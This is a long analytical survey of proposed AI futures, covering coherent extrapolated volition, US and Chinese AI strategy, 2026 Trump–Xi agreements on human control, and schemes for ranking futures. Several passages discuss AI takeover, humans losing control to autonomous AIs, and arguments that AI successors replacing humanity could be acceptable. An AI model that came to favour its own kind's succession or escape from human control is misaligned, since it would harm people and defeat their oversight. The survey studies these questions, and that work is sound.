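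Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that the AI should, for example, stop a machine that would kill people to make paperclips, because nearly everybody would object to it. The AI should not intervene over pizza toppings, because people would go on disagreeing about them. Yudkowsky did not intend a simple majority vote, since a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely rather than guess.

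He also meant the process to be a beginning. It could replace itself with a constitution, a legislature or anything else people would want, and it would leave options open where humanity had not yet decided. But much depends on the starting point, which programmers would have to choose.

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no reason to fight over what the AI is for. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice to give an atheist American who is building a superintelligence. The American would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an. The most useful advice they could give him is to distrust his present opinions and consult the wiser wishes of all humanity, and he would advise them to do the same. American and Chinese officials might likewise agree on such a procedure, because each side would expect better-informed people to come round to its view. They could agree most easily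 before anyone had run the procedure and seen the result.

Weights would be harder to agree on. Arbital recommends counting every living person equally. A commenter on the entry objects that this would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it probably wouldn't avoid conflict. States would face the same difficulty. Americans are about 4% of the world's people and Chinese about 17%, so if the United States led in AI, it would give up nearly all of its advantage with equal weights. Weights based on present power would suit it better but would offer little to anyone else.

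Arbital also considers the fear that most people, even when wiser, would happily own artificial beings as slaves. It proposes letting the project's contributors approve or reject the overall result, but not edit it. If the contributors were all from one country, that country would have a veto over humanity's wishes, and its rivals would have much less reason to trust the scheme.

Nobody could confirm beforehand that the AI had extrapolated correctly. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He points out that most Americans in 1800, even many opponents of slavery, would have recoiled from the America of 2000. A judge might veto moral progress for the same reason. But without a judge, a technical error could go through unnoticed.

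According to Arbital, the proposal is far too difficult for the first superhuman AI. The site recommends first building a limited system to get out of immediate danger, and attempting extrapolation with a later one. States would be racing to build the earlier, limited system.

### The missing transition

The survey finds the same gap in most of the visions it covers. They describe a stable world at the end but omit the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing quickly, the institutions for cooperation do not yet exist, and it is unsettled who will hold power. For instance, Paretotopia gives states a reason to share once they expect abundance, but someone who wanted to control the abundance might make a last attempt to seize power before it came. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped organise a 2025 workshop on life after artificial general intelligence, told the Schwartz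 Reisman Institute that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there" (*David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*).

Drexler at least outlines a transition. He expects that AI will at some point discredit the assumptions behind present policy, so that fighting over resources in the South China Sea, for example, looks absurd. Before then, he wants unofficial groups from rival countries to draft agreements that both the US military and the Chinese Communist Party could accept, so that governments have something to turn to when their old plans stop making sense. This precaution takes little effort, but it works only if governments have enough time and trust to use the drafts after the shock.

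The survey recommends faster development of tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking that promises are kept, because nearly every vision needs them. It also traces much of the disagreement between visions to different fears about the transition. People who most fear that small groups will misuse AI tend to tolerate concentrated power, while those who most fear lock-in prefer to spread power out and accept some disorder. Better evidence about whether AI favours attack or defence could narrow the gap between the two groups, even if they never agreed on what a good future contains.

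### Rules that protect choice and cannot be changed

An institution that prevents lock-in has to last and be hard to overturn. MacAskill lists this kind of stability as a feature of a viatopia. The survey accepts that a commitment to pluralism may itself be a form of lock-in, but it favors locking in a framework that leaves most other questions open over locking in any particular answer to them.

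A partial solution is to make the rules hard to change but not permanent. According to Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill compares his approach to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, which locked in a process for making decisions and left room for experiment. But a process can also fix an outcome. Three-quarters of the states can amend the American constitution, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. For more than two centuries, the smallest states have therefore kept an advantage they won in the original bargain.

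Advanced AI would make such bargains harder to escape. People have changed old constitutions by amendment, but also through civil war, reinterpretation and neglect. An AI that enforced exit rights faithfully and could not be corrupted would close the last three routes, just as the AI in the opening example does for its dictator. The two systems would differ only in what their rules allowed and who could amend them.

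It is also unclear when a viatopia should end. A reader of Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of MacAskill's essay, suggested that it never should, and that societies should always treat their answers about how to live as provisional. Otherwise someone has to decide when humanity has reflected enough, and could end the process early to suit themselves.

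For rival states, keeping choices open depends on the rule for amending their agreement. If the United States and China each had a veto, either could preserve an arrangement that favoured it indefinitely. Without vetoes, each would fear that the other might gather enough allies to rewrite the rules. An agreement that expired after thirty years would avoid both problems, but each side might spend its final years preparing for it to end.

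## How governments and AI companies define winning

The tests of survival, welfare and open choices do not depend on which country built the AI, but many officials and company leaders think the transition goes well if the right political system leads it. Those in the United States usually mean democracy, or simply America. Chinese official documents put less emphasis on a contest, but they also describe an international order that China wants AI to support.

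### The American argument

The best-known argument that a short lead in AI could be militarily decisive comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring decades of military progress within a few years. He estimates that the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

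Aschenbrenner argues that an autocracy that won the race could become as permanent as the regime in the opening example. Its obedient machines would prevent coups and uprisings, and its military lead would keep out foreign armies.

Aschenbrenner does not claim to know which values are correct, and he gives this as a reason to favour democracy, which lets people with very different values live together. His criterion for a good outcome is therefore close to the liberal pluralists', and he sees an American lead as the way to meet it. By the same criterion, it would also be a disaster if an American government used superintelligence to crush its opponents. He tracks growth in computing power, improvements in algorithms, electricity for data centres, the lead of American labs and how well they keep their secrets. These indicators help predict who will build superintelligence first, but not whether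 the winner will remain a democracy.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about what AI could do for people. He suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, but he saw no reason to expect it to favour democracy, since it also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the first as an attempt to show a civilisation that has dealt with the risks and uses AI to improve everyone's life.

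Amodei therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to take the lead by scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, even its opponents would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. He hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period when the Soviet collapse left democracies without a serious rival.

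Amodei has two criteria, people's wellbeing and the strength of democracies, and they can conflict. If China built superintelligence first, cured most diseases and gave the cures away, the outcome would be good for people's wellbeing but bad for the strength of democracies. He does not say how much of one he would give up for the other. He has since written more about abuses of AI within democracies. In January 2026 he called for "civil liberties-focused legislation" and great caution over autonomous weapons and surveillance (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

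The Trump administration's aim is more narrowly national. Trump opens the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House promises that winning will bring "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security for the American people". According to the plan's introduction, reproduced in the think tank CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The administration therefore promotes exports of American AI technology.

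Dominance depends on rank, so only one country can achieve it. If AI made Americans ten times richer and Chinese people twenty times richer, the United States could fail by this standard while its people flourished. The introduction also compares AI to the space race. That race had a clear finish, but landing on the Moon gave the United States no power over what the Soviet Union did next.

### China's official aims

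Three days after the American plan appeared, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out different aims. Its six principles are using AI for good, respect for national sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness, and open cooperation. The plan calls for AI to be an "international public good". Its 13 points include helping poorer countries build data centres, sharing data and open-source software, setting up joint laboratories, and testing AI systems for risks. The United Nations would be the main forum for agreeing on rules.

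An article in the state-run newspaper China Daily (2025) treats development as the central principle. In July 2026, China's main economic planning agency and other departments issued a further plan that includes access to data and computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

The main criterion is how the gains are distributed among countries, with each government free to choose its own path. This is closer than the American plan to Bostrom and colleagues' aim that everyone should benefit, but the benefits would go largely through governments. The 2025 document covers privacy and discrimination but not political freedom, and respect for sovereignty would give outsiders little say if a government used AI against its own citizens. It also contains no numerical targets for measuring progress.

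The principle of controllability does not specify which people should be in control, so a dictator who ruled through perfectly obedient machines would satisfy it. But it would rule out an AI takeover, which nearly every government wants to prevent.

China would also gain from some of these proposals. Removing "technology barriers" could weaken American controls on chips, and open-source cooperation could help Chinese models spread. China's domestic plans also aim for leadership in AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2025 it called for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Adoption is easier to measure than fairness or controllability, but a 90% rate wouldn't show whether people found AI useful or officials made them use it.

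### How AI would carry American values

People in Washington who want American values to prevail disagree about how AI would spread them. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) calls the most common view "breakaway tech dominance". On this view, a large American lead in AI would spread American ideas, just as Britain's industrial revolution helped spread British law, language and institutions around the world. The government would only need to make sure American companies moved fastest.

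Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, doubts that either country will get far enough ahead, because Chinese labs usually follow within months. He also wrote in June that many optimistic researchers were increasingly sceptical of a rapid takeoff in which AI improves itself. By September, Amodei was reporting that self-improvement had begun across the industry, which weakens the case for that scepticism.

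Other leaders think developers have to build values into the technology. Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". The Trump administration's order against "woke AI" applies only to systems that federal agencies buy. Drexel thinks the United States has no positive idea of what democratic AI should let citizens do. He fears that cheap authoritarian AI will outsell slightly better American products, which may themselves damage democracy through deepfakes and political manipulation.

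The internet is his best evidence that a technology does not simply carry its inventor's values. American engineers designed it to be open and decentralised, but China turned it into a system of censorship and surveillance. This example is also a problem for the plan to build values into AI, because the internet's designers had built their values into it. Values may be even harder to preserve in an open-source AI model, which anyone with enough skill can retrain.

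A smaller group would rely on agreements between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while they were still enemies. According to Drexel, Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953 laid the foundation for international nuclear inspections and made the United States look like the responsible superpower. He thinks American leaders could again gain influence by proposing rules that other countries would accept. He also wants a presidential council or congressional commission to decide what American AI should be for, which implies that the United States is competing to spread its values through AI without having decided what that would involve.

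### Which country is ahead

Bauschard asks what "leading in AI" means: on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. The answer depends on the indicator. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Earlier that year, Graylin put the gap at two to three months in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business in both countries, thinks the quality of the best model matters less than how widely people use AI.

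| Indicator | Who leads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for AI | United States | About nine times as much as China (Parrack) |
| Best models | United States | Two to three months (Graylin); rarely more than 6 to 12 (Amodei) |
| Most-used models on OpenRouter | China | Four of the top six in April 2026 (Graylin) |
| Industrial robots | China | 54% of installations worldwide (Graylin) |
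| Critical technologies | China | First in 66 of 74 that an Australian institute tracks (Graylin) |

Each figure measures less than it appears to. For example, developers use OpenRouter to access many companies' models, so its rankings don't count people who use ChatGPT directly.

A lead in AI models takes time to become a military lead. Graylin cites reports that the American military planned recent operations in Iran with a 20-month-old AI model, partly because certifying a new one can take more than a year. The lead also has to be long enough. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it might, a lead of 6 to 12 months would equal 5 to 10 years of ordinary progress, and a lead of 2 to 3 months would equal about two years. Both are well short of the 20- to 30-year lead that Aschenbrenner attributes to the coalition in the Gulf War, though the leader's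 AI could widen the gap if it improved itself fast enough.

Computing power and model rank measure how much a country could do with AI, but they would be just as high if the country were about to lose control of its systems. Adoption is closer to a measure of benefit, since AI that most hospitals and schools use probably does more good than AI that only wins benchmarks. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, a country could meet every adoption target and be worse off as a result. To find out whether the long-run outcome was improving, a government would also have to track things like how often AI systems act against instructions and whether citizens can still remove their leaders.

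### Gwern's question

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of a race what they would do after winning it. If the United States built artificial general intelligence (AGI) a year or two before China, China would then know that AGI is possible, could copy or steal much of the method, and would have every reason to hurry. Supporters of a race would need to say what the United States would do with its lead.

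If the United States built transformative AI first, it could sabotage Chinese AI programmes by hacking them, or seek UN approval to bomb them. It could also share the technology, or simply enjoy economic growth of 10% until China caught up. Gwern doubts that advocates of racing have chosen any of these options, or could ensure that a future government would carry out their choice. Asking the AI for a plan would not help if the only workable plans are ones the government already refuses to carry out. Gwern compares this to 1945, when the United States got the atomic bomb and immediately gave other countries a reason to want one. The mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow might have kept the American monopoly, but the government was never going to do it.

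Aschenbrenner gave one of the better answers in 2024. He proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer its rivals a deal to avoid provoking a desperate last attack. The rivals would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence and rules for its safety. In return, they would share in its peaceful benefits, and the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs. He expected China to accept because it could no longer win.

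This plan fits poorly with the reason for racing. If the great danger is that AI could make a dictator impossible to remove, a promise of non-interference leaves everyone he rules in that danger, and AI for peaceful purposes could still help him watch them. The deal would mainly protect people in other countries. Amodei's coalition is more ambitious, since it would trade benefits for support in promoting democracy. But an autocratic government that expected the coalition to undermine it would have more reason to refuse, and perhaps to attack before the coalition became too strong.

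Both plans also require the leader to verify that its rivals have stopped trying to catch up, because it would lose its advantage if they succeeded.

Another answer is that a lead gives a country time to make its AI safe. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead could use some of its lead this way, while a country two months ahead could not. This would be a good use of Gwern's year, but it does not explain what happens once a less careful rival has the same technology.

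Defenders of racing can also argue that the goal is only to stop an autocracy from winning first. Drexel thinks the Manhattan Project was justified in this way, because it would have been catastrophic if America's adversaries had got the bomb first, even though the American monopoly lasted only four years. Gwern replies that Germany and Japan had no serious rival projects, and that the Manhattan Project's leaders should have reconsidered when they learned this. The defensive argument therefore depends on evidence about what the rival is doing. It also justifies a much smaller lead than dominance would require.

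The technology writer Dan Wang doesn't think the AI race has a finish line. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he doubts that superintelligence would give either country a decisive advantage, because the other would follow closely. He would rather both countries tried to "win the AI future" by generating more electricity, strengthening manufacturing and helping companies and workers use AI. This avoids Gwern's question, since such competition never ends, but it also removes the permanent prize that made racing seem worth great risks. Sam Roggeveen, the article's author, thinks the choice depends partly on whether the two countries are in a struggle for survival, as in the Second World War, or a long contest for advantage, as in the Cold War.

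### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in Washington they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The White House added that they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse.

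*'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Trump resisted new limits on AI at the same meeting. A few days later, he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

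Trump and Xi's public positions had changed little when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi again asked that AI stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), stressed "strategic stability" and announced that the two sides would draw up an action plan for it.

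Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures for AI, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

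Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Involved" could mean that an officer examines every target, or that an officer approves a thousand targets in a minute because an AI recommended them. An army that examined every target would be slower than one that simply approved the AI's recommendations, and neither country has said how it would check what the other was doing.

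The presidents could agree on human control because it lets the United States keep its lead and China keep its political system, which is how each country defines winning. Chips are harder to agree on because American controls are meant to preserve that lead, and China wants them removed. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that new American restrictions on advanced AI chips had caused friction just before the meeting.

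### Amodei slows down

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale up quickly. By late 2026 he still wanted them to lead, but more slowly. The plan he published in September had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and those countries would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. In his November essay, Amodei praised the new incident hotline with China but wanted to keep the chip controls.

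He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers that define it, harder to steal. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

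If Anthropic were 6 to 12 months ahead of its Chinese competitors and those competitors kept working at the same pace, a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of its lead. The United States as a whole might lose nothing, since other American companies could carry on. Better security against theft could also protect the lead. So Amodei is using part of his lead for safety, much as Aschenbrenner suggested, though on a small scale.

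*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states an objection to slowing down in its title. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, but he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, and he points out that a company does not have to be in first place to set a good example.

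Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why an AI company should decide the pace of AI development, especially one that is winning. Amodei does want laws that would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Until such laws exist, Anthropic decides for itself how long to wait. The company had gone public less than two weeks before he announced the delay, and its public shareholders may care more about its revenue than about which political system leads.

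## How the same future is classed under different criteria

Some writers classify possible futures by who holds power and others by how people fare, so the same future can count as a success under one criterion and a failure under the other.

### Three ways of sorting futures

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve scenarios for life after advanced AI in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a line or two. The scenarios differ mainly in who controls superintelligence, if anyone builds it. In "Enslaved God", people confine it and use it to produce wealth, which can serve good or bad ends. In "Benevolent Dictator", the superintelligence runs society. In "1984", a human surveillance state bans research on superintelligence, and in "Reversion", people return to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish.

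Control doesn't explain all twelve scenarios, though. An AI rules over humans in both "Benevolent Dictator" and "Zookeeper", but most people approve of the dictator, while the zookeeper's humans feel like caged animals. AIs replace humanity in both "Conquerors" and "Descendants", but in "Descendants" people leave gracefully and regard the AIs as worthy heirs. So how people feel about the outcome decides which scenario they are in. Their feelings are a doubtful guide if the AI can shape them. In "Protector God", for example, a hidden AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny. A hedonist could be delighted with this, but anyone who wants humans in control would have to call it a failure.

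*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, first sorts futures by two questions of fact: whether AI fizzles out and, if it doesn't, whether civilisation recognisably continues. If AI disappoints, the result is "AI-Fizzle". If AI succeeds and civilisation continues, the result is either "Futurama", in which AI is a tool that does much more good than harm, or "AI-Dystopia", in which it brings surveillance, mass unemployment and a tiny rich elite. If civilisation changes beyond recognition, the result is either "Singularia", where AIs treat people as benevolent gods would, or "Paperclipalypse", where they kill everyone.

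The worlds within each pair differ in how humans fare. Futurama and AI-Dystopia have similar technical assumptions, and Aaronson and Barak accept that people might disagree about which of the two a given future is. They modelled their list on the five possible worlds Russell Impagliazzo described for complexity theory in 1995. Mathematical proofs could settle which of Impagliazzo's worlds we live in, but no proof could separate Futurama from AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs belonged, Aaronson replied that people who would love being cyborgs could place it in Singularia, people who would hate it in AI-Dystopia, and everyone else in Futurama.

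*Four visions of Transformative AI success* (Byrnes, 2024) sorts people's hopes for transformative AI by who would make the decisions. Some people want AI helpers that do what their human supervisors intend. Others want autonomous AIs that act on their own judgment of what is best, human brains with greatly enhanced intelligence, or no transformative AI at all. Byrnes places most people at the leading AI labs in the first group, but he doubts that helpers would remain helpers. People who let their AIs act quickly without supervision would have an advantage over those who didn't, so human supervision could soon disappear. Once autonomous AIs reach roughly human level, he expects biological humans to lose their influence over the future within years, except where the AIs choose to consult or protect them.

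That would be a failure of human control, but people might still live well. The AIs could care for them as people now care for infants and retirees, who often do fine without earning anything. Byrnes's categories leave open whether people would live well, just as Aaronson and Barak's leave open who governs Futurama.

### Six futures and five tests

The table applies the five tests to six futures. Few writers have judged all six, so most entries follow from the tests' definitions.

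| Future | Survival and human control | Closeness to the best achievable | Safety, distribution and continuity | Open choices | The right system wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich permanent autocracy | People survive but lose control | Low, unless the ruler aims at the best | Safe and rich, but power is concentrated | Fails | Depends on whose autocracy it is |
| Rich oligarchy in a nominal democracy | People survive, but most lose control | Low, perhaps better if the oligarchs trade | Income may be shared, but power is not | Open on paper only | Passes in name |
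| Several bargaining powers | Passes if they avoid war | Possibly high through trade, but threats could ruin it | Power is spread out, but rivalry weakens safety | Passes while the balance lasts | Fails for anyone who wants dominance |
| Indefinite halt to AI | Passes at first, may fail if permanent | Low, unless value has a low ceiling | Safe and stable, but loses the benefits | Passes only if people can lift it | Nobody wins |
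| Flourishing AI successors without humans | Fails for humans, may pass for intelligent life | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Fails people alive today | Open to the successors only | Fails for every government |
| Comfortable civilisation that never leaves the solar system | Passes | Near zero or mostly great | Passes | Passes if people could still leave | Depends on who leads it |

A permanent autocracy fails the test of open choices whatever the ruler does, but its score on Forethought's scale depends on the ruler's aims. A wise dictator who filled the galaxies with the best possible lives would score close to 1. Few people expect this outcome, and those who value autonomy would dispute that the lives were the best possible. The verdict is least stable under the political test. An American dictatorship that dominated the world would meet the White House's standard of technological dominance, but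 it would also be the disaster that Aschenbrenner wants an American lead to prevent.

The oligarchy is harder to classify because its institutions look healthy. Suppose ten families own all the important AI, voters still choose the president, and no president can raise revenue or defend the country without the families' consent. A forecaster who counts democracies would count this country as one. Kulveit and colleagues would probably call it disempowerment, and the elections might make it harder to reverse by hiding how little power voters had. If the families were slightly generous, everyone could still have an excellent income. This future might also score higher than an autocracy on Forethought's scale, because ten owners with different values can trade with one another, which a single ruler cannot do.

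A future with several bargaining powers is classed most differently under the political test and the test of open choices. A government that wants dominance has failed if its rivals are still strong, but a liberal pluralist values their strength because it keeps other ways of life available. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, doubts that such a balance can last, because a ruler whose servants are computers can reprogram them to want to obey, whereas kings have always had to worry about rebellion. Tomasik expects power to end up in one place eventually, either because one faction wins or because the factions make a stable agreement. An agreement might preserve much of what the pluralist wants, but conquest would turn this future into an autocracy.

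People who put survival first disagree about an indefinite halt. MIRI wants one because it expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. But Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent and drastic loss of potential, so a permanent halt that kept humanity from most of what it could have achieved would also count. Byrnes supports delay, other things equal, but calls stopping forever "crazy". He thinks that nobody today can know which AI policies will make sense in 50 years, let alone 50,000, and that a friendly superintelligence would be wonderful.

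He also doubts that anyone could enforce a permanent halt. He suspects that human-level AI could run on a single consumer graphics chip if people knew the right algorithms. Governments would then have to stop research on algorithms, including much of neuroscience, or send police from house to house to confiscate chips. If a halt had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. A halt strict enough to last might need the surveillance state of Tegmark's "1984" scenario, which would meet the criterion of human control but be a bad outcome for most humans.

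The largest numerical disagreement is over a comfortable civilisation that stays at home. Suppose a common-sense utopia, which nobody living there would want to escape, exists only around the Sun when about 10²² stars are within reach. If value is linear in resources, this world could achieve at most about 10⁻²² of the best achievable value. If value has a low ceiling, it could achieve more than half. It therefore passes the test of survival but fails the linear version of Forethought's test. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a world with such a tiny score as barren.

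### Who counts

Aaronson and Barak separate Singularia from Paperclipalypse by what happens to humans. In a comment on their post, Isaac Grosof objected that he feels no special tie to his own species. He would call a future good if some beings in it had joyous and fulfilling lives, whether or not they were human, and bad if nobody ever did again. Yudkowsky, also commenting, explained that he had used paperclips to stand for results that look worthless even from "the most embracing cosmopolitan perspective on value". Yudkowsky and Grosof might therefore agree that flourishing successors would be worth having, and disagree about how likely AI is to produce them.

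Byrnes takes a position between theirs. He dislikes the idea of creating a new intelligent species when most people don't want one, but if humans do die out, he thinks leaving conscious successors, which he calls a "consolation prize", would be much better than leaving none. He would want their consciousness to resemble ours, with an innate tendency to care about friendship, compassion and beauty. One of his readers found it strange that people discuss replacing humanity as an interesting difference in values, since nobody would seriously consider a proposal to replace a single ethnic group. This comparison is a strong objection to bringing about the replacement, but a weaker one to merely ranking a universe with happy successors above an empty one.

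Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reduce the choice to a single number, λ, which runs from 0 to 1. Their formula for total welfare is

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) [U(C) + λ × V(X)] dt

Here U(C) is the utility people get from what they consume, V(X) is the utility of AI activity that serves the AI's ends instead of people's, and r is the rate at which future welfare is discounted. Welfare at any moment is U(C) plus λ times V(X). Catalini and colleagues call λ = 0 the "Parasite View", in which AI is a tool and whatever it uses for its own ends is wasted. At λ = 1, the "Successor View", AIs are humanity's descendants and the resources they take are an inheritance. Human consumption could then fall to zero without making the outcome worse overall, provided the AIs gained enough.

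With invented numbers, and ignoring discounting, the ranking reverses:

| | Human utility | AI utility | W at λ = 0 | W at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep control | 100 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Successors replace people | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The two futures are equal when λ is about 0.34, so even someone who gave AI utility half the weight of human utility would prefer the successors. The result also depends on the 300. If AI systems feel nothing and their utility only counts goals achieved, many people would replace the 300 with zero, and λ would no longer matter.

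The formula has a narrower meaning than its general shape suggests. X covers only AI activity that humans have not verified and that has drifted from what they wanted:

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

L is the amount of AI labour, s is the share of it that humans can verify, and τ measures alignment from 0 to 1. If L is 100, s is 0.6 and τ is 0.75, then X is 0.25 × 0.4 × 100, or 10. If alignment were perfect, X would be zero. A society of perfectly aligned digital minds who loved their lives would therefore add nothing to W even at λ = 1, although misaligned ones would. The AI term would have to cover the wellbeing of all digital minds to settle how much they matter in general.

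Discounting is also a problem for judging the long run. If λ is 0, r is 2% a year and human utility would otherwise stay constant, W would be less than 2% lower if humanity died out 200 years from now than if it survived forever.

Catalini and colleagues hope that people will not have to choose a value for λ. If technology extended human minds enough to keep up with AI, humans and advanced AIs might come to hold the same beliefs about the physical world, and their preferences might converge too. But they acknowledge that a shared understanding of physics doesn't guarantee shared goals. For example, rival governments can agree on the facts about nuclear weapons and still target each other with them.

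Even in a world where humans remain, counting digital minds can change how almost any of the six futures is classed. Forethought describes the risks of giving digital beings too few rights and too many. If people own them as they own software today, they may live much worse lives than they could have had. On some views the ownership is wrong even if they enjoy their work, and switching them off may be a death. If digital beings instead get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they will soon outvote humans on everything. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance could regard this as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile. People may also decide whether digital minds count by what is convenient, for example by training AI advisers to tell them that AIs are only tools.

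The rich autocracy, the oligarchy and the comfortable civilisation could each be good for humans while depending on trillions of miserable digital workers. An indefinite halt would prevent that misery, but also trillions of happy digital lives. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

Happy digital workers can also make a future worse on some views if each exists only long enough to finish one task. Suppose a trillion of them each enjoy a lifetime total of 0.01 units of wellbeing. On the total view, they add 10 billion units of value, but on a critical-level view with a threshold of 2 units per life, each one counts as 0.01 − 2, or −1.99, so together they subtract about 2 trillion.

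Who counts as a person also affects how states would divide the gains from AI. Under a treaty that gave every person an equal share, Americans would receive about 4%. If the United States alone created as many digital citizens as there are humans on Earth, and the treaty counted them, the American share would rise to 52%. A country that expected to build fewer digital minds would have a strong reason to deny that they were persons, whatever those minds actually experienced.

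### Futures worse than extinction

Most arguments for putting survival first assume that survival is better than extinction. Suffering-focused writers, who give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, do not assume this. They would rank an empty universe above a future with enough misery in it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's “Better Futures”* gives examples of how humanity could produce such a future. People might spread suffering wildlife across the universe, ignore the interests of digital beings, or punish wrongdoers far too much. An immortal dictator could punish digital prisoners with no natural limit on the length of their sentences.

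How much misery it takes depends on its weight. Suppose a share m of all lives are miserable, the rest are equally happy, and one miserable life counts as much as k happy ones. The average value of a life is then

V = (1 − m) − k × m

This is negative, and so worse than extinction, when m is above 1 ÷ (1 + k). With MacAskill's weights of four to ten, the limit is between 20% and 9% of lives. For someone who weighs suffering a thousand times as heavily as happiness, it is about 0.1%. Anyone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would reject a future with even one life of extreme suffering, unless the alternative contained more such lives.

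Moving only extinction up the ranking keeps the six futures in the same order relative to one another, but changes whether making survival more likely does any good. Giving more weight to suffering can also reorder the six futures. On a linear view that values happy lives, a civilisation that stays in the solar system wastes nearly all potential value. Forethought notes that from some suffering-focused perspectives, settling other star systems could be a moral catastrophe however people divided them up. The civilisation that stays in the solar system would then be among the best of the six. An indefinite halt would also rank higher, because the ability to run huge numbers of conscious minds creates a risk of suffering on an enormous scale, which Byrnes and others call an "s-risk".

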